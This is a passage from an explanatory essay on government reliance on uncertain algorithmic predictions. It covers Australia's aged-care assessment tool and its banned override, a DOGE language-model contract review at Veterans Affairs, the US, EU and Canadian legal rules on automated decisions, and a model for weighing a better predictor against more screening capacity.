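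Nobody can observe directly how much help a person needs, so the result is uncertain even when every answer is accurate. The answers can also be wrong. An article in Aged Care Insite points out that the tool includes 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate, and argues that the errors compound. If each test were right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 11 would be right for only 57 percent of people. That exaggerates the problem, because assessors don't use every test with everyone, and one wrong result may not change the class. More seriously, the article says there are no studies of how well these assessments predict the services people go on to use or what happens to them.

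### No override

Since November 2025, assessors have had to accept the class the tool gives for continuing help at home. If the result is level 5, "the assessor will accept this", according to the department's talking points. Assessors can depart from the tool only to recommend certain other kinds of care, such as short-term restorative care, end-of-life care or a place in a residential home. The department's reason was that the Aged Care Rules prescribe the criteria for each class, so in its view an official has no power to approve a different one.

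Earlier guidance had promised an override, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Senators heard at a hearing that the decision to remove it dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for if they could not change the result. In its internal notes, the department answered that assessors use clinical judgement to fill in the assessment accurately and then work with the person on a support plan.

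The software kept an override button for the permitted exceptions, and users were asked to give a reason. The department planned to monitor the button's use and correct organisations that used it outside the guidance, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. By limiting overrides to these exceptions, the department lost useful information. If assessors had been able to record that they thought a level 3 should be a level 4, the department would have had a list of suspected errors to examine, even if it had accepted none of the changes. It did ask for feedback and say it would monitor the formula's results, but neither provides a case-by-case record of assessors' disagreements.

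### What the 2023 trial could support

The department often cites a trial in defence of the tool. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023), issued under the department's earlier name, records that assessors completed 22,002 assessments between April and July 2023. But Liao reports that a later Senate hearing revealed the algorithm had never been trialled before the rollout. These accounts can both be true, because assessors tried out the questions on real people and the department then used the answers to develop the formula, which is different from validating the finished formula. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* adds that the department consulted no outsiders on the final version.

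The department had hired an actuarial firm, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data. The firm mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would work alongside funding assessments without directly determining anyone's funding. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a while without financial consequences. The review's scope did not include whether the system would be good enough to remove the human decision-maker, and the firm did not examine the modelling. It urged the department to validate the data further instead of relying only on the firm's opinion.

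The review found gaps in the data. Assessors had used each of the scales for incontinence and depression with fewer than 3 percent of the 22,002 people, or at most about 660, probably because few people met the criteria for them. They had also rarely used the main tests of cognition in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. A formula built on these data could work well for most older people but poorly for someone with an unusual combination of problems.

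Taylor Fry understood that substantial testing would come before implementation and would help determine how much final say a human kept. The government decided to remove the human override well before the tool took effect. It has not published strong evidence that the formula did not need one.

### 989 requests for review

People who disagree with their class can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year, under the old assessment system. The monthly rate therefore rose roughly tenfold. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests.

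| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published figures | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either confirmed or changed, it changed 59 percent. That isn't the tool's error rate, because people with good reasons to object are more likely to ask for a review, and the government's critics had publicised the tool widely. A new law and a new programme also started on the same day as the ban on overrides, and they may have caused some of the increase.

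The small number of requests isn't reassuring either. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, so well under 1 percent of people asked for a review. But the people assessed are old and often ill, they may not know how the formula used their answers, and they have four weeks to object.

A review may also be unable to fix the formula. A reviewer who has to apply the same rules can correct an answer that the assessor entered wrongly, but a person whose answers were all correct and whose class was still too low would get the same class again.

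### The people the formula may miss

Some of the reported problems concern facts that the formula handles badly or doesn't consider. Liao reports that the government announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease in June 2026, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgently some of them needed help. Palliative Care Australia, which represents providers of care for the dying, told Aged Care Insite that the tool doesn't specifically assess palliative needs (*Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*). An assessor visiting the person at home could notice these faults but couldn't correct the result, because overrides were banned.

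Individual stories are harder to interpret. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reports that a man died after the system rated him a low priority, but his death alone doesn't show that a higher rating would have helped him. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that are "all too often accelerating decline". The others include long waits, higher prices and the way older people have to share the cost, and nobody has separated the tool's effect from theirs.

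Older people and their families, assessors, journalists and politicians revealed the problems. In April 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible reviews.

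### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how their answers led to the result (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026).

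The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. The first was that people should be able to have an automated decision reviewed and read a plain explanation of it, and that anyone should be able to see the rules and algorithms behind it. The second was for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

In October 2025, an official had discussed the first of these recommendations in an internal email, writing that independent experts could examine the algorithm because "it is not a black box model". A year later, the Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. Both descriptions can be right, because a formula its owners can easily read is still opaque to people who haven't seen it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026,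 less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

The department responded that the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations predated both the current tool and the current law.

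The Ombudsman did not check whether the tool's results were clinically right, or work out how often they were wrong. The Senate passed a motion that describes the tool as "systematically under-assessing" older people's needs. That may be true, but the public evidence so far consists mainly of individual cases, expert opinion and the reviews. The Ombudsman's criticism is better supported because it doesn't depend on the error rate. If an agency doesn't know how often its formula is wrong, it has little basis for forbidding everyone to correct the results.

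### The government's defence and the override bill

The government's best argument is consistency. Aged-care funding is limited, and a formula gives two people with the same answers the same amount, whichever assessor they see. Assessors can disagree about the same person, and an older person with a confident, articulate family might gain more from an override than one who lives alone. Mark Butler, the health minister, also notes that a royal commission on aged care recommended the new assessment system. Rae has said the system is "delivering faster, more equitable and fairer outcomes", and rejects the comparison with Robodebt.

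A formula can be consistent and still inaccurate, though, for example if it places everyone with a certain illness one level too low. The comparison with Robodebt is only partly fair, because in aged care a trained person meets the applicant and collects current information, whereas Robodebt relied on an old annual total. But in both cases, the person affected has to contest a result that officials treat as final.

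Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill to restore the override. According to Liao, it would have let qualified assessors vary the result, required decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and given anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they thought the algorithm's result was wrong. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill passed the Senate with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The House of Representatives later rejected it, according to Aged Care Insite.

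Rae said the bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and mean longer waits for care. Egan calls these claims unsubstantiated. Overrides could cost that much only if assessors raised many people's funding. If the cost estimate is roughly right, either assessors would be too generous with public money, or the formula gives many people less than a trained professional thinks they need. The government could find out which by asking assessors to record their own judgement in a sample of cases and having independent clinicians examine the disagreements.

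Instead, the government has made smaller changes. The officials who approve assessments can now send one back if they find an error. A process for exceptional circumstances should start in January 2027. Under the plan Rae described, these officials would refer difficult cases to the head of the department, who could use discretion. Rae expects this to affect only a "small number of people". An independent review of the classification and priority formulas is due to report in the first half of 2027.

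Sending an assessment back makes sense when an answer is wrong. But assessors who can change the answers and not the result may be tempted to adjust the answers until the formula gives the level they think is right, as some child-welfare workers did in Feely's research. The person might then get suitable care, but anyone who later used the data to improve the formula would be relying on false answers.

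### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In early 2025, the cost-cutting team DOGE used a language model to look for contracts to cancel at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces. ProPublica obtained the tool's code and instructions, and reported in June 2025 that the tool had labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

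The tool gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which often don't describe the work in detail. The model's instructions were to keep contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag those for work that the department's own staff could easily do. The model had no information about what the staff could do, and the tool didn't give it a useful way to abstain.

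Most of the failure came from the way DOGE had set up the task, but the model also made errors of its own. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. It was an older general-purpose model, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes of this kind. But a current model given the same opening pages would still have to guess what the rest of the contract covered and whether staff could take over the work.

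It is less clear how far officials treated the labels as settled. The department said its employees, including contracting experts, reviewed the flagged contracts before any decision to cancel. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This doesn't prove the model caused any particular cancellation, since officials wanted to cut contracts anyway and might have chosen some of the same ones without it. The engineer who wrote the code told ProPublica that the tool had made mistakes and that nobody should simply do what it recommended.

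Contractors lost business in these cancellations, and the department's staff had to defend or replace the services. Veterans could also have been harmed, but the harm would be hard to trace. A patient whose treatment is delayed because a machine's maintenance contract was cancelled is unlikely to know that a language model had flagged the contract.

### How typical are these cases?

We can't tell from these cases how often public agencies misuse predictions, because people investigated them after something had apparently gone wrong. Systems that work attract much less attention. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, children did better when child-protection teams could see a score. Amsterdam's welfare model is better known than that trial, even though the city abandoned it after a pilot, before it could do harm on the scale of Robodebt.

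Some failures are also easier to notice than others. Robodebt and MiDAS sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people, who then had a reason to ask whether the calculation was right. The governments still took years to admit the problem. People whom a system wrongly leaves alone or overpays have little reason to complain. An older Australian who is put in level 4 but should be in level 5 still gets some help and a letter with an official classification, and may never find out that it was wrong.

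## What does the law require of an agency that relies on an uncertain prediction?

The Australian government stopped using averaged income to raise debts under Robodebt only when it conceded in court that those debts had no legal basis. But few laws specify how sure an agency must be before it acts on a prediction. American courts mostly apply old rules that require agencies to give reasons and hear from the people they affect. The European Union and Canada have added rules specific to automated decisions.

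### Arbitrary and capricious decisions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets American courts set aside a federal agency's rule or decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies must show their work, as Orbea and Froude put it in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*. Judges look at whether the agency considered the important parts of the problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence, not whether they would have made the same choice.

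The Supreme Court set out the usual test in 1983, after the road-safety agency dropped a rule requiring carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had learned that most carmakers planned to fit detachable belts, and it no longer knew how many people would use them. The Court accepted that agencies have to make policy without knowing everything, but held that an agency can't justify a choice just by citing "substantial uncertainty". The agency had to explain why the evidence favoured repeal, and why it hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

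The same month, the Court let the nuclear regulator license power stations on the bold assumption that permanently stored waste would release no radioactivity. The regulator won because it had examined and disclosed the uncertainty.

Judges review computer models in much the same way. In 1981 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld pollution limits for new coal-fired power stations that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had based partly on a model. The court listed safeguards for using such models, including public access to the assumptions and "the admission of uncertainties where they exist". According to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, an agency must therefore explain a model's assumptions and methods, defend any part that somebody challenges, and be aware of the model's limits.

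The same court has been less patient when an agency knew that its predictions were failing. EPA used a laboratory test to predict what would leak from buried aluminium-smelting waste. The liquid at a real landfill contained more arsenic and fluoride than the test predicted, and in 1998 the court struck down the standard that relied on the test. In 2001 the court sent back EPA's forecasts of fuel use by power stations because some states had already passed the level forecast for 2007. EPA kept the forecasts, explained the mismatch better, and won in 2004.

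None of these models used machine learning, but the rule should also apply to models that do. An agency must address the uncertainty it knows about and explain its choice in light of that uncertainty. It doesn't have to quantify the uncertainty or reach any particular level of accuracy.

### Coglianese on validated tools and the ozone limit

Cary Coglianese, the University of Pennsylvania law professor who gave the ozone example in The Regulatory Review, argues that almost nothing in American administrative law inherently prevents an agency from relying on an AI tool it has validated, even to make policy. An agency can validate a tool for a narrow, recurring task by comparing its results with real outcomes or with human decisions.

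Coglianese goes further, arguing that if an agency can show that a tool does better than people, deliberately refusing to use it "would almost certainly prove to be arbitrary and capricious". This is a prediction about what courts would do. Such cases will probably be rare, because whether a tool is "better" usually depends on which errors matter more, as it did in the Wisconsin bail trial. An official who rejects a tool because its developers weighed the two kinds of error wrongly isn't being arbitrary. The argument is much stronger for a tool that makes fewer errors of both kinds at a similar cost.

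Coglianese got ChatGPT to recommend, in completely confident terms, lowering the ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. This recommendation is hard to validate because EPA sets essentially one national limit per pollutant, so nobody can count how often such recommendations are right.

An agency can gather evidence about a model's reliability even when the decision it faces is a one-off. No election or war happens twice, but anyone can check whether the events a forecaster called 80 percent likely happened about 80 percent of the time. EPA could ask a model for 200 forecasts about the effects of other rules, such as how far hospital admissions would fall. If the model gave each forecast an 80 percent chance and 160 came true, officials would have a decent reason to take its ozone forecasts seriously. The test would need outcomes that couldn't have been in the model's training data, which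 might mean waiting years. Ozone might still be unlike the other cases.

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't determine the limit, though, because the Clean Air Act requires one that protects public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Two officials could agree on every forecast and still choose limits of 60 and 65 because they disagree about how much margin is adequate. No later measurement would show which of them was right. Coglianese's conclusion therefore holds for the recommended limit, but not for all the predictions behind it.

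Neither the head of EPA nor the agency's human advisers have a known accuracy rate for ozone limits, and courts don't ask for one. They ask for evidence and reasons, which an AI model could help to supply. Coglianese objects that language models predict likely words and don't compare the consequences of policies. This fairly describes a quick answer from a chatbot, but current models can work for hours, gather studies and run the calculations for several possible limits. If officials checked and published such an analysis, they could use it to defend the limit, and the model's role in writing it would matter much less.

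It is less clear whether a court would ever learn what the model did. The Notice & Comment contribution on models argues that an agency using a language model in rulemaking must explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it validated the outputs and why it considers them reliable. Another contribution there predicts that courts will judge the reasons given in the final rule, and will look into the use of AI only if something makes them suspect officials relied on it too much.

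Both could be right in different cases. An agency that cites a model's output as evidence will have to defend it. But if staff get an answer from a model and then write a good explanation themselves, judges will probably never see the model's uncertainty or errors. This could matter often. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* note, cites a count of 157 uses of AI and machine learning across 64 federal agencies as early as 2020.

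### Due process and a secret score

People who lose a job or a benefit can also turn to the Constitution, which forbids American governments to take away liberty or property without due process of law. Property includes benefits a person is legally entitled to. Since a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability payments, courts have weighed the person's interest against the government's, taking into account the risk of a mistake and how much another safeguard would reduce it. This resembles the reasoning behind a threshold, because an agency has to do more before it acts when a mistake is likelier or would do more harm.

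But the Court didn't require a measured error rate. The two sides' figures for how often officials' decisions were reversed ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. The Court said that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness, and let the government stop payments before holding a full hearing. The results of Australia's aged-care reviews are also hard to interpret, because the reversal rate depends on which decisions are counted.

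The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) lists Arkansas, Idaho, Texas, Michigan and Wisconsin among the states where automated systems have gone wrong. A Texas case about schoolteachers best shows how due process applies to a score that nobody can check. The Houston school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved compared with those of other students in the state. A private company calculated these scores with a complicated statistical model, which it kept secret even from the district. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low score. The district didn't audit the scores, and mistakes were hard to correct because recalculating one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

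The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge rejected its argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for firing anyone, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools which may produce only marginal results". But the judge let the teachers go to trial on a second claim, that they had no meaningful way to check that their own scores were right. The company could keep its trade secrets, though the district might then have to stop using the scores to fire people. The two sides settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

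This was one trial judge's ruling and not a final judgment, so other courts don't have to follow it. A district could have met the objection about secrecy by publishing its whole formula, even if the scores stayed just as noisy. Due process gives people a chance to find mistakes in their own case, but it does little for someone whose score was calculated correctly and is still a poor prediction.

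### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The Act isn't meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life. The provider, usually the developer, must state in the instructions the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act doesn't define "appropriate". CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025) explains that the law covers so many techniques and uses that useful general criteria are hard to write.

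The word "accuracy" also leaves providers a lot of room. The benefits office's model is 91 percent accurate, and a provider could declare that figure without mentioning that 70 percent of the model's flags are wrong. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps the agency interpret the output. They must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Neither article requires the provider to report calibration or the system to show how uncertain an individual score is.

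The oversight rule more directly addresses acting on a doubtful score. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and disregard or reverse it. These people must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute.

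The Act's wording is weak because someone can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider could argue that a warning on the screen is enough, although a written warning made no significant difference in the experiment on predicting reoffending. The Act also sets no test for whether overseers can catch errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes up that problem. The Act prescribes a specific check only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

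The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the agency's own duties when it uses the system. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The duty to suspend is the Act's clearest requirement to act on doubt, but an agency that doesn't look hard for errors may never find a reason to suspend the system.

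People affected by a decision have the right to ask the agency to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The agency doesn't have to tell them how uncertain the prediction was. If the officials don't understand the model either, their explanation can't resolve what Almada calls automated uncertainty.

### When the EU rules apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

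| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | A duty to improve staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 changes weakened |
| 2 August 2026 | The right to an explanation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as deciding on public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

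If a city starts using a benefits model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the model's design, the city has until August 2030 to comply.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation starts on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It isn't clear what a claimant who asks for an explanation before then is entitled to.

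The amendments also let agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in their systems when no other data will do, subject to strict safeguards. This removes an obstacle to measuring errors by group, but the new provision doesn't require agencies that use the systems to look for bias. Employers using AI must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of it, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

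### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to many scores since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and, most usefully for public agencies, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 applies to fixed formulas too, as long as they process personal data.

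In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an organisation to avoid the rule by having an employee make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's probability of repaying her debts, and a lender had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but withheld the details as trade secrets and said that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making a decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked.

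The ruling concerned a private lender that got its scores from another company, so it doesn't quite settle what happens when a public agency both calculates and uses a score. The reasoning does seem to cover a city that buys risk scores from a vendor and nearly always follows them. The Court gave no percentage for how often a score must be followed to count as being relied on "strongly". Allegheny County investigated only 66 percent of flagged calls, so its workers would have a fair argument that they made the decisions themselves. Australia's aged-care assessors would have almost no such argument, because they have to accept the formula's result. A European agency that wants to stay outside Article 22 should therefore record how often its staff override the score, and whether they had the time and information to do so.

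The test is how heavily people rely on a score, so a score that officials follow almost automatically counts as a decision whether it is well calibrated or useless. The Court said that a national law authorising such decisions must require suitable statistical methods and measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies, but it didn't specify what level of error is acceptable.

People subject to these decisions can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court held that the organisation must explain in an understandable way how it actually used their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. Even so, people aren't clearly entitled to a margin of error. The Commission's 2025 package also included changes to data protection law, but negotiators had not agreed on them by summer 2026, according to White & Case.

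### Canada's directive and the US memorandum

Canada's 2019 federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including systems that apply fixed rules. A department must complete a questionnaire about the system and publish the results. The answers place the system on one of four levels, according to how serious and lasting its effects could be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

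The levels depend mainly on the stakes. A department can reduce its impact score by 15 percent if its safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points. A system that scored 55 percent, just inside the third level, would then drop to the second and no longer need a person to make the final decision. This gives departments a reason to adopt safeguards, but it also lets a department with good paperwork remove the person who might have noticed a bad prediction.

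Departments must test for bias and unfair results before launch and monitor outcomes afterwards. They also report in the questionnaire whether staff can override the system and whether the department logs those overrides, a record that Australia's aged-care department chose not to collect. The directive doesn't require a measure of uncertainty for each prediction, and it doesn't apply to the provinces, which run many benefits themselves.

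The equivalent American document is the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. An agency can't avoid these requirements just by adding a human reviewer, which makes the memorandum stricter on this point than Article 22 of the GDPR.

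Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If a vendor won't share its code or data, the agency can send the system test cases and examine the answers. The agency must also assess whether the data suit the purpose and compare the expected benefits with its existing process. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following the minimum practices, and must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

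Limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it, as far as law and policy allow. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency simply for skipping the tests.

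### Would these rules have exposed the benefits office's error?

In the hypothetical benefits office, claims in the highest band had an average score of 70 percent, but only 40 percent of them were overpaid. The office could have followed most of these rules without discovering the gap.

| | Must the agency measure uncertainty? | Must it disclose uncertainty? | Must it act on uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|
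| Arbitrary-and-capricious review | No set measure | Yes, if it is known and important to the choice | It must explain its choice |
| Due process | No | Only what a person needs to contest the result | More safeguards when errors are likelier or do more harm |
| EU AI Act (high-risk rules) | Accuracy, using measures the provider chooses | Provider tells the agency, but nobody has to tell the claimant | Suspend the system if it may endanger health, safety or rights |
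| GDPR, Article 22 | No set measure | The logic, but not clearly the margin of error | Safeguards depend on reliance, not on uncertainty |
| Canadian directive | Testing and monitoring, with no set measure | Publish the impact assessment | A person decides at the two highest levels |
| US memorandum | Testing before use, with no set measure | Publish waivers, but not necessarily error rates | Stop using AI that doesn't comply |

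The office would have the best chance of finding the gap under the American memorandum, because a test against real outcomes could include a calibration table. But a test that reported only overall accuracy might also satisfy the memorandum. None of the rules clearly requires the office to check a random sample of the claims it didn't flag, so it could report every result it had and still not know about the 200 overpayments it missed. The rules also don't require a developer to check whether an equally good model would have flagged different people.

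Legislators have a reason to be vague, since a measure of accuracy that suits a fraud score would make little sense for an ozone forecast. But they could require each agency to publish a measure that fits its own decision. For instance, an office that stops payments on claims scored at 95 percent or more might have to report how many of those claims turned out to be overpaid.

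## Should an agency improve the model, examine more cases or stop using it?

Once an agency knows how often its model is wrong, it can pay for a better model, hire staff to examine more cases, or stop using the model. Agencies with a reasonable model often keep refining it, but examining more cases may do more good.

### Better predictions or more staff

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares improving the model with examining more cases in programmes that try to find the people in greatest need, such as the jobseekers who will be out of work longest. The analysis uses four quantities.

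- The **share found** is the percentage of the target group that the agency examines. The benefits office's model, which catches 300 of 500 overpayments, has a share found of 60 percent.
- The **screening capacity** is the percentage of all cases that the agency can examine.
- The **variance explained** measures how closely predictions follow outcomes. It is 0 percent if the model does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 100 percent if it is perfect.
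- The **prediction-access ratio** is the increase in the share found from extra capacity, divided by the increase from a better model. The comparison is usually between equal steps, such as 20 more points of capacity and 20 more points of variance explained.

Suppose an employment office wants to reach the 20 percent of jobseekers who will be unemployed longest. It can interview 20 percent of them, and its model explains 25 percent of the variance. If outcomes and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

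share found = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(capacity), Φ⁻¹(target); ρ) / target.

Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of people fall. Φ₂ is the probability that two correlated quantities both fall below their points. Their correlation, ρ, is the square root of the share of variance explained. Here ρ is 0.5 and both points are −0.84, so Φ₂ is 0.087. Dividing by 0.20 gives 0.44, so the office finds 44 percent of the people it is looking for.

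| Per 100 jobseekers | Found | Missed | Interviewed but not in the target group | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 9 | 11 | 11 | 44% |
| Capacity rises from 20% to 40% | 14 | 6 | 26 | 69% |
| Variance explained rises from 25% to 45% | 11 | 9 | 9 | 54% |

Before rounding, the extra capacity adds 25.4 percentage points to the share found and the better model adds 10.8, so the prediction-access ratio is about 2.4. The office should hire more interviewers unless doing so costs more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

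### Where a better model pays most

The answer changes if the model is very bad or nearly perfect. The next table shows how much one more percentage point of each kind adds to the share found, using the same formula with capacity and target group both at 20 percent.

| Variance explained now | One more point of variance explained | One more point of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
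| 25% | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 99% | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

A model that explains none of the variance in outcomes does no better than picking people at random, so even a little information helps a lot. The share of people found depends on the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Increasing the variance explained from 0 to 1 percent raises that correlation from 0 to 0.10, while going from 25 to 26 percent raises it only from 0.50 to 0.51.

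When a model is almost perfect, the people it still misclassifies are very close to the cut-off. There are enough people there that even slight noise puts a noticeable number on the wrong side, and removing that noise sorts them all correctly. This helps only if the office can interview about as many people as there are in the target group. If it could interview many more, it would reach those people anyway.

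Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues therefore call prediction "a first and last-mile effort". Most public programmes are somewhere in between. The paper proves that small increases in capacity help at least as much as equal improvements in the model whenever the model explains between 15 and 85 percent of the variance, the target group is between 3 and 50 percent of the population, and capacity is no larger than the target group. When capacity is tiny, the benefit of adding capacity can be much greater than that of improving the model. An office that could interview only 1 percent of jobseekers would find at most a twentieth of its target group even with perfect predictions.

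### A test on German jobseekers

Real outcomes don't follow bell curves, so the researchers also used administrative records of 553,980 spells of unemployment among 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a machine-learning model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011, then tested it on spells that began in 2015. They left this gap because a real office has to wait years to learn how long people stayed out of work.

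The model explained 15 percent of the variance in how long people were unemployed, which is typical for this kind of task. About 15 percent of spells lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment. An office that examined 10 percent of cases would have found 28 percent of these long spells, and one that examined 25 percent would have found 56 percent. An office would have had to examine about 40 percent of cases to find three-quarters of the long spells, and most of the cases it examined would not have become long-term.

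As in the theory, an office generally found more people by raising the share it could examine by 10 percentage points than by raising the share of variance its model explained by the same amount. The main exception was an office that chose people at random and could already examine at least a tenth of them. It would have gained more from using a model. The researchers simulated better models by shrinking every error in the same proportion, but a real improvement might reduce errors much more for some jobseekers than for others.

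A decision tree with four levels of questions fits on a sheet of paper. It explained about 5 percentage points less of the variance than the complex model, and the share it found was 1 to 8 percent lower. An office could use the simple version, which caseworkers can understand, and spend the money it saves on more interviews.

### When a wrong check does harm

The whole analysis assumes that false positives do no harm. This is reasonable when the agency is offering help, because a needless interview takes perhaps an afternoon of a jobseeker's time. It is a bad assumption for fraud checks, which can delay someone's income.

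If the same figures applied to a fraud check, doubling capacity would find three more cases per 100 people than the better model, but would also wrongly check 17 more people. Leaving aside the cost of each improvement, doubling capacity would be the better choice only if finding one case were worth at least six wrong checks.

For the benefits office, catching an overpayment was worth 19 needless phone calls, so it should make more calls. If catching one were worth only 4 needless calls, as a threshold of 20 percent implies, the office should improve the model instead. If a flag stops the payment, and a wrongful stop is 19 times as bad as a missed overpayment, neither change is nearly enough. Even the better model would be wrong about 9 of every 20 people it flagged, so the office should not use it to stop payments. The benefits office's figures would be somewhat different because overpayments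 are rarer, but its choice would depend on the same comparison.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

The share found also counts people as successes once the agency has examined them, whether or not this helps them. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System shows why that matters. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran this set of machine-learning models, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. Schools could see the estimate and a label of low, moderate or high risk.

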